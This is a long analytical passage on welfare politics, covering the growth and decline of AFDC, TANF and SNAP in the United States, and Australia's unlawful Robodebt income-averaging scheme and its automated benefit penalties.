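### Did riots raise the caseload?

If disorder makes governments expand relief, the welfare rolls should have grown most where there was most disorder. Albritton (1979), in *Social Amelioration through Mass Insurgency?*, tested this with the data Piven and Cloward had used and found no support for the connection. A defender of the theory can reply that riots had national effects. Fires in Detroit might frighten Congress into a programme that also raised the rolls in quiet counties, and a comparison between places would miss that. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because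 the 1960s provide only one case at the national level.

Most earlier studies had found that governments respond to unrest, and Fording (2001), in *The Political Response to Black Insurgency*, examined why. A "pluralist" government expands relief because unrest has drawn its attention to real grievances, while on the "social control" theory, which is close to Piven and Cloward's, it does so to restore order. Because both theories predict more relief, Fording also looked at prisons. A government that wants order may lock up more people, but one that wants to meet a need has no particular reason to. He found much support for the social control theory in AFDC rates, incarceration rates and Black political violence across the American states in the 1960s and 1970s.

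If Fording is right, the unrest that won concessions also brought repression, which seems to have outlasted the concessions. Oliver, in *Repression and Crime Control*, describes massive repression that did not ease when the riots did. Davey calculates that AFDC reached 42% of people below the poverty line in 1975 and 33% in 1990, and takes this as evidence that governments neglect poor people who do not protest. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the number of people on AFDC rose slightly, from 11 million to 11.4 million, while the number in poverty rose by 8 million. If many of the newly poor had no children at home, the share would have fallen without any change in how offices treated mothers.

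The cities that had riots were changing in many other ways too, so a correlation between riots and caseloads may reflect some of those changes. Goodman-Bacon and Cunningham used a better design, though it tests the effect of lawyers, not riots. They compared 251 counties that got a legal services office between 1965 and 1975 with similar counties that did not. Officials had awarded the grants for these offices quickly and without much of a system, which makes it less likely that they picked counties where the rolls were about to grow anyway. Before the offices opened, AFDC participation in the two groups moved in parallel. Afterwards it rose in the counties with offices, and by 1984 it was 14% to 26% higher than it would otherwise have been, a difference of between 249,000 and 424,000 cases.

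The estimate was similar in counties that never had a riot, and it hardly changed after Cunningham and Goodman-Bacon allowed for local welfare rights groups. They ran the same test on community health centres, which the same federal agency funded in a similar way, and found no effect on AFDC. *Changes in Family Structure and Welfare Participation since the 1960s* (Cunningham and Goodman-Bacon, 2025), the journal version published six years later, still reported a persistent increase.

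This is the best evidence that poor people without jobs can gain through the law, but the local offices account for only part of the growth in AFDC participation between 1964 and 1984. Their share was 18% to 31% in the counties that had them, and at most 15% across all the metropolitan counties in the study. Those figures leave out the effect of the Supreme Court victories, which changed the rules everywhere at once and so do not show up in a comparison between counties. The figures also do not show whether Congress would have paid for the lawyers if there had been less unrest in the country.

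### Migration, federal rules and votes

Critics of the disruption theory have offered several other reasons for the growth, including that poor people moved to states with higher benefits. Berry, Fording and Hanson found that differences in benefits did not cause large numbers of poor people to move, and that a state's benefits relative to its neighbours' had only a slight effect on the size of its poor population. People did move north for work, and some ended up on relief, but much of that migration happened in the 1940s and 1950s, too early to explain by itself why the rolls rose sharply after 1964.

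A second explanation is that the federal government changed the rules. From 1961 it let states pay AFDC to two-parent families with an unemployed parent, but this part of the programme had only 50,000 to 60,000 cases through most of the decade. Handler and Hollingsworth thought the amendments of 1956, 1962 and 1967 had little effect on AFDC either. The federal rules that the courts imposed probably mattered more, and these resulted from claimants' own lawsuits.

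Electoral competition is a more plausible explanation for the growth in the welfare rolls. National Democrats needed Black votes in the northern cities, and new programmes were a way of winning them. Piven and Cloward include this in their theory, arguing that disorder frightens politicians most when their coalition is already unstable. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of riots from that of votes. Elections could also hurt claimants. In 1961 the city of Newburgh, New York, adopted a harsh plan for cutting its welfare rolls, which attracted wide support. The controversy helped persuade Congress to authorise work requirements the next year.

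None of these explanations is that governments treated the mothers better because they needed their work. Unemployment was falling for most of the late 1960s, so employers may well have wanted more workers, but by Piven and Cloward's own account, a demand for workers was a reason to restrict relief. The growth of AFDC is therefore hard to reconcile with a strict version of the state-dependence argument, and much easier to explain if votes, lawsuits and the fear of disorder count as power in their own right.

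### Computers after the court victories

If Eubanks is right that the computerised search for fraud was a backlash against these victories, it came quickly. She told Adler-Bell that the new tools were in use by 1971. By presenting the tools as a way to improve efficiency, officials could tighten the programme without an open political argument.

The motive is believable, since an office that could no longer refuse a mother because of her boyfriend or her recent arrival in the state had more reason to look for mistakes in her paperwork. But the main evidence Eubanks gives in the interview is the order of events and the later fall in the share of poor people on cash aid. A tripled caseload would have been reason enough to buy computers. The computers also didn't soon empty the rolls. Families filed 665,000 applications for AFDC in the first quarter of 1975, nearly three times as many as in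 the same quarter of 1965.

Eubanks also says the new systems reduced caseworkers' discretion, which she counts as part of the crackdown. But claimants' lawyers had spent years trying to reduce that discretion, because caseworkers had used it to turn mothers away. Her claim about what officials wanted would be much stronger if the states that lost most often in court had also been the first to computerise, or had cut more eligible families afterwards. Without such a comparison, it is a plausible guess.

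## American cash and food aid since 1996

In August 1996 Congress abolished AFDC. Its replacement, Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), now helps fewer than a quarter as many families as AFDC did in its last year. The National Welfare Rights Organization had gone bankrupt 21 years earlier, so its collapse can't have been the immediate cause. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research group that opposes much of the 1996 law, compares the number of families on cash aid with the number of poor families in *TANF Is a Vital Resource for People Facing Hardship*:

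| Year | Poor families with children (millions) | Families on cash aid (millions) | Families aided per 100 poor families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 4.22 | 3.47 | 82 |
| 1983 | 6.12 | 3.63 | 59 |
| 1987 | 5.72 | 3.72 | 65 |
| 1991 | 6.48 | 4.43 | 68 |
| 1996 | 6.40 | 4.38 | 68 |
| 2001 | 5.31 | 2.16 | 41 |
| 2006 | 6.04 | 1.90 | 31 |
| 2011 | 7.37 | 1.97 | 27 |
| 2023 | 4.69 | 0.96 | 21 |

The last column is only roughly a percentage, because some families on aid are above the poverty line. AFDC's coverage fell in the early 1980s after Congress tightened the program's rules, then partly recovered without a national movement behind it. The steepest fall came after 1996. A statutory right to aid had protected mothers who had little power of their own, but they could not stop Congress from repealing it.

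### From an entitlement to a fixed grant

Under AFDC, a family that met its state's rules had a legal right to the money, and the federal government paid a share of whatever the state spent. TANF ended both arrangements, as the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* (2026) explains. By statute, TANF is not an entitlement for individuals. Each state gets a fixed sum based on federal spending there in the early 1990s, and may use it for four broad purposes, including supporting poor families and promoting marriage. A family with an adult on aid can get federally funded help for five years at most, and states must penalise families in which the adult refuses to work. The right to a hearing that claimants had won in *Goldberg v. Kelly* did not protect them from changes to the rules.

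States, as well as mothers, face a work requirement. In principle, half of a state's TANF families must be working or preparing for work, but this target falls by one percentage point for every 1% by which the state's rolls have shrunk since a base year. A state with a quarter fewer families therefore has to reach only 25%. The target falls by the same amount whether the state finds a jobless mother a job or discourages her from applying.

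All the states met the main standard in fiscal year 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* (2025), they generally did so by shrinking their rolls and aiding families who already had work, rather than by getting unemployed claimants into training or other activities. Some states send working families as little as $8 to $10 a month, mainly to count them toward the standard.

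### The arithmetic of a frozen grant

Congress set the basic grant at about $16.5 billion a year and has never raised it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) averaged 160.5 in 1997 and had reached 334.98 by August 2026, so prices have risen by a factor of about 2.09. The grant now buys what $7.9 billion would have bought in 1997, a loss of 52%. Congress never voted for a cut of that size, but leaving the dollar amount unchanged had the same effect. The grant would have to be about $34.4 billion today to keep its original value.

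The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports that the real value of TANF benefits has fallen in 43 states since 1996, and by about 53% or more in the 13 that cut their benefits or never raised them. In July 2023, the maximum monthly benefit for a mother with two children was $204 in Arkansas and $1,243 in New Hampshire.

Cash also takes a much smaller share of the budget. *TANF 101* (Lower-Basch and Burnside, 2026) puts basic cash aid at 71% of federal and state TANF spending in the 1997 fiscal year and 21.8% in 2024. In 2025 dollars, it fell from nearly $28 billion to $8.4 billion. These figures imply a total budget of about $39 billion in both years, so inflation cannot have caused most of the fall in cash aid. As the federal grant lost value, states reported more of their own spending as part of the programme, including some they would have made anyway. The money now pays for child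 care, nursery schooling, tax credits for low-paid parents and child protection. Much of this helps poor families, but the tax credits don't help parents without jobs.

States held about $8 billion in unspent TANF funds at the end of fiscal year 2024, and Tennessee had saved about three and a half years' worth of its grant. These reserves are evidence against the theory that governments ration aid because they have little to spend.

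Falling need does not explain the shrinkage either. Between 1996 and 2023, the number of poor families with children fell by 27%, while the number on cash aid fell by 78%. In a 2025 brief, the Congressional Research Service estimates that 79% of people who qualified for cash aid received it in 1994, compared with 26% in 2018.

### What the law's defenders can claim

Defenders of the 1996 law point out that the share of single mothers with jobs rose from about 58% in 1993 to about 75% in 2000. The official child poverty rate fell from 20.5% in 1996 to 16.2% in 2000, although opponents had predicted that the law would push more than a million children into poverty.

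Not all of this was due to the law. Employers were hiring heavily in the late 1990s, and Congress had recently enlarged a tax credit that tops up the wages of low-paid parents. The cash aid rolls had been shrinking since March 1994, more than two years before the law passed.

Randomised trials avoid this difficulty because both groups face the same economy. In the 1990s researchers evaluated 11 local pilot programmes that required some families to work in return for cash aid and exempted others. *Thirty Years of Evidence Show TANF Policies Reduced Access to Cash Assistance* (Trisi 2026) summarises the results. Trisi works for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities and thinks the law failed, but some of the findings support its defenders. The work requirement raised employment during the first two years in eight of the pilots and reduced poverty by an average of 2.1 percentage points across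 all 11.

The work requirement also raised the rate of deep poverty, meaning an income below half the poverty line, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. Some mothers found work and earned more than they had received in aid, while others lost the aid and found no steady work. The employment gains also faded. By the fifth year, in five of the eight pilots that had raised employment, families without a work requirement were at least as likely to be working. Many mothers would evidently have taken jobs later without the requirement.

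Those results come from a decade when jobs were fairly easy to find. When the 2008 recession made jobs scarce, TANF expanded little. Between 2006 and 2011, the number of poor families with children rose by 1.33 million, while the number on TANF rose by only about 65,000. Under AFDC, the number of poor families had risen by about 760,000 between 1987 and 1991, and the number on aid by about 715,000. AFDC responded less well from 1979 to 1983, when Congress was restricting eligibility. Its rolls grew by only 163,000 while the number of poor families grew by 1.9 million. But its federal funding at least rose automatically with the rolls. Under TANF, a state that wants to help more families in a recession has to find the money itself, cut something else or hope for an emergency grant, such as the $5 billion Congress provided in 2009.

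### Do 42 million claimants have more power?

Mothers on Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) were few and unpopular, and many of them were Black. Trisi cites studies finding that, other things being equal, states with larger Black populations have harsher and less generous TANF rules. Food aid is a fairer test of whether large numbers can protect claimants. About 42 million people, or one American in eight, received it through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) in an average month of the 2025 fiscal year. They lived in every state, and grocers and farmers had a financial interest in their spending.

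Congress nevertheless cut SNAP in the budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cut at $187 billion through 2034, or about 20%. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) calls it the largest in the programme's history. The law extended SNAP's existing work requirement to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. It also charges states with high payment error rates, starting in October 2027.

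Before most of this took effect, SNAP payments stopped. The federal government shut down on 1 October 2025 because Congress had not agreed on a budget. SNAP depends on money that Congress votes each year, and in late October the Department of Agriculture announced that it would pay no benefits for November. Those benefits cost more than $8 billion a month. The department had a contingency fund of roughly $5 billion but argued that it could not legally use it to pay them. Social Security pensions were paid as usual because they do not need a yearly vote.

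States, cities and charities sued. On 31 October federal judges in Massachusetts and Rhode Island ruled in their favor, and the administration agreed to make partial payments. On 6 November the Rhode Island judge, John McConnell, ordered it to pay in full by the next day. Several states began sending out full benefits. On the evening of 7 November, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson of the Supreme Court paused the order while an appeals court considered it, and the department told states to undo the full payments they had made. For several days, the amount of food aid a family had depended on how quickly its state had acted.

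The Supreme Court extended the pause on 11 November and never settled the dispute. The next day Congress passed a law that reopened the government and funded SNAP until the end of September 2026, and states restored full benefits over the following days. The lawsuits got some money to claimants sooner, but the rest came only after Congress voted. The number of people affected may have helped bring about that vote. Some of the Democratic senators who voted to end the shutdown cited the loss of food aid.

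The July law has had a more lasting effect. The number of SNAP claimants fell 14%, from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials blamed on their trouble applying the new rules. Nationwide, about 2 million of those who left the programme were children, whom the work requirement does not cover. The Trump administration disputes that the law caused the decline, as Castro (2026) reports in *Millions of children lose SNAP benefits as Medicaid changes loom*. But unemployment stayed at around 4%, so a surge in hiring is not a good alternative explanation.

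The Congressional Budget Office expected SNAP participation to fall by about 2.8 million people in the 2026 fiscal year, but the drop is likely to be about 4.5 million. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities thinks the most likely reason for the larger drop is that states will be billed for errors in the future. Overpaying a family counts as an error and may cost the state money, but wrongly turning the family away does not count. The Center's paper *To Mitigate Unfolding Hunger Crisis, Congress Must Delay the SNAP Cost Shift* (2026) describes states that ask claimants to document what they earn from begging, or to get a neighbour's statement about who eats in their home. TANF's credit for smaller rolls gives states a similar incentive.

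SNAP claimants' large numbers gave them some protection, but not much. Their programme kept its basic form but lost 14% of its claimants in about a year, whereas TANF's rolls halved in the five years after 1996. Unemployment was low both times and lawmakers wanted more claimants to work, so the economy had not suddenly stopped needing these people. This fits Piven and Cloward's account of why governments restrict relief better than it fits the state-dependence argument.

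### Medicaid after the midterms

The 2025 law also brought work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. From January 2027, most states were to check that adults covered under the programme's recent expansions were working, studying or volunteering. Nearly 20 million people have this coverage. Supporters say the rule will keep benefits from people who do not deserve them and save $300 billion over a decade. Critics expect many people who meet the requirement to lose coverage over paperwork, which they will have to complete twice a year instead of once.

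On 13 November 2026, ten days after the midterm elections, the administration let states wait another six months before enforcing Medicaid work requirements. *Trump administration delays Medicaid work requirements by six months* (Nather and Bettelheim, 2026) reports that state officials had warned they were not ready. States that wait must still check who meets the requirement, but they need not cut anyone off until 1 July 2027. They have until 11 December to decide. By late November about a dozen had said they would wait, while Iowa planned to start on 1 December.

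The Democrats who won control of Congress want to go further and reverse the changes. They will have more than 250 of the 435 seats in the House. In *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare*, Freking (2026) expects early votes there on strengthening Medicaid. A bill would then need 60 votes in the Senate and would probably face a presidential veto. Senate Republicans have proposed delaying the states' new SNAP costs by a year, in a farm bill that would cut the programme further. An election can bring claimants new allies within months, but the American constitution makes it much harder for those allies to repeal a cut than to block a new one.

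All these work requirements assume that jobs are available, though the 2025 law makes some allowance for places where they aren't. A state can generally exempt an area from SNAP's work requirement only if unemployment there is above 10%. Before the law, it could also qualify an area by showing that it had too few jobs. For Medicaid, a state can ask for an exemption for counties where unemployment is at least 8%, or one and a half times the national rate if that is lower. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If automation eliminated many jobs and the people who lost them stopped looking, the official rate could stay below these thresholds, and states would keep cutting off claimants who had no jobs to take.

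## Robodebt: automated debt notices in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, like the new American rules, penalized people who couldn't produce the right paperwork, but it did so by demanding back benefits already paid. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used software to compare the earnings claimants had reported with their tax records, often years later, and billed people who could not explain a difference. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had no legal basis for debts calculated in this way.

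### Income averaging

Australian law bases unemployment benefit on what a claimant earned in each fortnight, so that somebody who loses a job gets help while the income is missing. The tax office's records show only what an employer paid over a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt's software divided that total equally among the fortnights in that period, a method known as income averaging.

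Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 over 13 fortnights, or A$1,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in them. The software divides A$13,000 by 26 and assigns A$500 to every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 from the benefit office in each fortnight she claimed.

Suppose the benefit rules, simplified here, let her earn A$100 a fortnight before her benefit falls, then cut it by 50 cents for every dollar above that. An income of A$500 a fortnight would have cut her benefit by A$200, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in total. A standard 10% penalty raises the alleged debt to A$2,860, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income in the fortnights when she was working, but this doesn't offset the error because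 she claimed no benefit then.

Income averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but most people who need unemployment benefit for part of the year do not. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia wrote that this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge, since claimants' jobs are often casual or short.

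### How mistakes became cheap

Catherine Holmes, a retired judge, later led a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, into the scheme. Her overview, available in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the Department of Human Services checked incomes before 2015. Officers reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, choosing those that seemed most likely to involve a large overpayment. An officer would read the file, contact the claimant and, if that did not settle the matter, ask the employer for detailed pay records. The department had to establish that a debt existed.

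Robodebt shifted the work of resolving income discrepancies from department staff to claimants. The department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, with as little staff work as possible. A letter told each person to go online and explain the difference. If the person did not reply, or could not disprove the tax figure, the software averaged the income and raised a debt. The department then deducted money from current benefits, took tax refunds or passed the case to debt collectors.

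The department could therefore raise a debt against a claimant who did not respond, and it had good reason to expect that many would not. In its 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact. Some had moved house since they last claimed and never got the letter. Others logged in and confirmed their yearly income, which was correct, without knowing that the software would spread it over months when they had not worked. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

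People who wanted to object had a hard time. The reviews went back about five years, but the department's website had told claimants to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The notices did not explain how the debt had arisen, and the staff who designed them left out the compliance team's telephone number so that people would have to use the website.

Officers had previously spent their own time checking suspicions that turned out to be mistaken. Robodebt shifted that work to claimants, who spent days looking for old payslips, at very little cost to the department. If a claimant gave up, the department made money. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

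However, the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, which offset some of the savings. The department never came close to its savings target.

The savings target was a large part of the motive. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, most of it through Robodebt. Ministers also presented claimants as people who needed watching. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, said in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Holmes found very little fraud in the benefit system. She blamed politicians of both main parties for giving the opposite impression, which she said they did because attacking claimants is an easy way to win votes.

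Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law. A paper Morrison signed in February 2015 mentioned that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later left out averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would not change. A bill to legalise averaging would have had to rewrite people's entitlements for past years, and Holmes thought it would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and from the public. The existing law therefore gave claimants some protection, if somebody could get it enforced.

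### Complaints, an ombudsman and a tribunal

Resistance began publicly within months of the full launch, when people shared their experiences online under the hashtag #NotMyDebt and a campaign of that name collected their stories. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and broadcasters repeatedly reported on debts that were plainly wrong. Some people had first heard of their debts from a debt collector. There was also an account of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister in December 2016 and explained what was wrong with averaging.

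Holmes thinks the government should have dropped or drastically changed the scheme at that point. Instead, ministers attacked the people who complained and insisted that the government was recovering taxpayers' money. The publicity was embarrassing, but the government could tolerate it as long as it could say that the debts were lawful.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal departments, examined the scheme in early 2017. The Department of Social Services gave him a new internal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for the 2014 advice, the department also gave him an untrue explanation of why that advice no longer applied. In April he reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and ministers cited his report in defence of the scheme for the next two years.

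Some claimants appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn officials' decisions. Several of its members ruled that an averaged income could not, by itself, prove a debt. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, whose ruling would have been much harder to ignore, but it never did. It corrected each individual case as ordered and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants could not easily learn that someone with the same kind of debt had won. Unlike American welfare offices after *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the department could act first, and each person had to know enough to challenge it.

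In a 2018 ruling, one tribunal member relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal. The ruling finally worried the Department of Social Services enough that it asked a private law firm for advice. The firm's draft advice, delivered in August, concluded that the law did not permit averaging. The department never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.

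### Deanna Amato's A$1.48

Two Federal Court cases in 2019 led the government to change its position. In the first, brought by a claimant named Masterton, the government's lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish her debt. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping this would end the case.

The second claimant, Deanna Amato, was a 33-year-old council employee. She found out about her debt in January 2019, when the government took A$1,709.87 from her tax refund. It had sent its letters to an address where she no longer lived, according to Pedestrian.TV's *Victorian Woman’s Robodebt Ruled Unlawful In Federal Court*. The government had originally demanded A$2,754. When officials recalculated the debt with better information, they found the government had overpaid her by A$1.48, according to SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case*.

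Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took her case. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence of a steady income. On 19 November, a week after Victoria Legal Aid filed its arguments, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. Six days later it conceded the case. According to the Canberra Times, the government also admitted that the 10% penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful. In *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now?*, Carney (2019) pointed out that legal experts had explained the error three years earlier.

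Other claimants began a class action on the day of the announcement. The case is named after Katherine Prygodicz, who had twice faced demands for more than A$14,000. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the part of the case about money it had no right to collect. The government then agreed to refund or cancel every debt that relied on averaging. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June. The government settled the rest of the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start.

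In 2021 the Federal Court approved the A$112 million settlement, which included legal costs. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the sum as interest on the money the government had wrongly held. Almost a third of the people in the class action received no payment, according to Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021), in *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*. Justice Murphy called the scheme shameful, but he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a blunder over a conspiracy as the explanation.

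### What the royal commission changed

He might have written something different if he had seen the evidence that emerged later. In 2022 voters replaced Morrison's government with a Labor one, which set up the royal commission. Holmes could compel people to testify and departments to hand over papers. She heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. In July 2023 she reported that officials had been dishonest and colluded to hide that the scheme had no legal basis, and she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

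The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, publication of the rules and algorithms such systems use, and a body to audit them. Commissioner Holmes also wanted the new tribunal to publish important benefit rulings, and asked the government to consider the public value of legal aid when setting the budget. SBS reported that she would have preferred higher benefits for everyone to a compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex.

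The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not begin its investigation until April 2025, 21 months after the referrals. In March 2026 it found that two of the six people referred had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors because it lacked enough evidence that a criminal court could use. Key admissions that witnesses had made to the commission were not admissible.

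The inquiry mattered more for compensation than for punishment. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* explains that in 2024 two members of the class action asked to appeal against the 2021 settlement, arguing that their lawyers had not had the evidence Holmes later uncovered. They could now claim misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official knowingly or recklessly misuses public power. The government agreed to a new settlement without admitting liability.

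Justice Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs, in addition to the earlier A$112 million. People made mentally ill by a relative's death can claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Beach wrote that there were many documented deaths connected with the debts. According to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, he gave particular thanks to Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, whose sons Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick took their own lives after receiving debt notices.

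About 125,000 people have registered for the settlement. After the A$35 million commission for the company that financed the appeal, the average payment would be about A$3,500, though people who take a small fixed payment will get much less than those who can prove serious harm. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028, nearly 12 years after the department began sending 20,000 letters a week.

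### Power without economic leverage

Nobody in the Robodebt case threatened to stop working or paying taxes. The Australian state needed claimants about as much in November 2019, when it stopped using income averaging, as in July 2015, when it started, so the state-dependence argument doesn't explain why their treatment improved.

The hope of budget savings and the low reputation of claimants explain the choice of target better than a lack of economic usefulness does. Many of the people who received notices no longer claimed benefits. Amato had a job and paid tax, so the government needed her as much as it needed her colleagues, but unlike them she had a record of past claims that it could search for debts.

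Voting does not explain why the scheme ended. The government won re-election in May 2019, while Robodebt was running, and abandoned the scheme six months later under the prime minister who had approved the original plan as a minister. A later change of government led to the inquiry, which in turn led to most of the compensation.

The government stopped averaging income because it faced losing in court. Claimants could mount a serious challenge because the law based their benefit on their real fortnightly income and because somebody paid for lawyers, as the US federal government had done for American mothers in the 1960s. Journalists and campaigners kept public attention on the scheme in the meantime and probably helped the lawyers find people willing to sue.

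Automation helped the claimants in one respect. The department had made the same legal mistake in hundreds of thousands of cases, so a single argument could defeat it in all of them. A debt of a few thousand dollars is rarely worth a lawsuit, but together the claims were large enough to attract a commercial funder.

Good evidence also supports the gloomier reading. The government took more than three years after the first wave of bad publicity to agree to repay the money, and throughout that time it had legal advice that should have led it to stop. Claimants won individual cases at the tribunal, but this changed nothing for anyone else. The institutions responsible for catching unlawful decisions mostly failed, and Holmes found their failure as disheartening as the dishonesty.

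It is also unclear whether the cost will deter another government. SBS puts the total at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the two settlements and all the debts the government refunded or cancelled, to which it was never entitled. The settlements alone come to about A$660 million, or A$1,500 for each person who received an unlawful demand. This is a large sum, but taxpayers will pay it rather than the officials and ministers responsible.

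### Automated penalties return

A second automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, ran throughout Robodebt's last year and continued after Robodebt ended. Since 2018 it has penalised claimants who miss appointments, job applications or other compulsory activities. The government pays private companies to help people find work, and these companies set most of the tasks. Claimants collect demerit points for missing them, and those who collect enough can lose one week's payment, then two weeks', then the benefit itself.

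Until 2022, the law required officials to cancel the benefit of a claimant who repeatedly missed tasks without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then let officials decide whether cancellation was appropriate, but nobody changed the software. Once an official recorded that a claimant had no reasonable excuse, the computer still cancelled the payment. Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people unlawfully lost their benefits this way. In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, traced the error to a misunderstanding within the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). The policy team thought the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood the new law.

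DEWR paused these cancellations in July 2024. It paused another kind in September, after finding that the software had been misapplying a four-week deadline since December 2020. The number of people who lost money is disputed. Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 had their payments cancelled illegally. That estimate must include far more than the cancellations under the single rule behind Anderson's count of 964.

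Robodebt seems to have made officials somewhat quicker to act. DEWR paused the cancellations without a court order and has begun inviting people to apply for compensation. But Anderson found a significant delay between the discovery of the error and the pause. Even after the pause, the employment companies and the software could still suspend payments, a milder penalty that stops the money until the claimant complies. ACOSS reported that they did so to hundreds of thousands of people every quarter.

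On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed two of the paused penalties. It can again suspend the payments of people who refuse suitable work, and cancel the benefits of people who have been suspended and do not do what it asks within four weeks. The department has corrected the deadline and rewritten its letters. It expects to bring back the remaining penalties in early 2027. Simon Duggan, the department's most senior official, promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that humans would be involved in key decisions before those penalties return.

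Claimants' organisations want the whole system abolished. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), five groups that advise DEWR on the reforms objected that the department had not shown how it would prevent further unlawful decisions. They said that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled in the year before the pause, and that people who call for help with an unfair penalty routinely wait over three hours. The Labor government, which had set up the royal commission, resumed the cancellations despite these objections.

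Anderson also pointed out that unemployment in Australia was 4.1% when he wrote, already below the 4.5% or so that the central bank thought the economy could sustain without rising inflation. A significant number of people would therefore probably be unable to find work however hard they tried, but would still have to prove that they were looking. This bears on a future with fewer jobs, because the government can evidently go on punishing claimants who don't search even when there isn't a job for every claimant.

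The same 2022 law that softened the penalties also required the head of DEWR to issue binding safeguards for automated employment services, covering fairness, privacy and freedom from bias. DEWR had a draft by 2023 but postponed issuing it after the royal commission into Robodebt recommended common rules for automation across government. Anderson thought the department should have issued the safeguards and revised them later if necessary. DEWR consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and restarted the cancellations the next month without waiting for the final version.

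## Pensioners: people outside work who keep their benefits

Most people over 65 no longer work, and governments do not expect them to start again. If a state looked after people only because it needed them, it would treat pensioners at least as badly as other claimants. Instead, pensions are among the safest benefits in rich democracies. During the US government shutdown of autumn 2025, food aid stopped, but Social Security, the public pension system, paid as usual. Within democracies, pensioners are the strongest counterexample to the state-dependence argument.

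### How Social Security made old people politically active

Older Americans are unusually active in politics. In a 1996 survey, people aged 65 and over were 7% more likely to vote than people aged 35 to 64, and 27% more likely than younger adults. Twelve per cent of them had given money to a campaign, compared with 9% of the middle group and 3% of the youngest. *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell, 2002) reports these figures and explains that they are odd because people with little money or schooling usually take less part in politics, and older people had the lowest household incomes and the least schooling of any age group.

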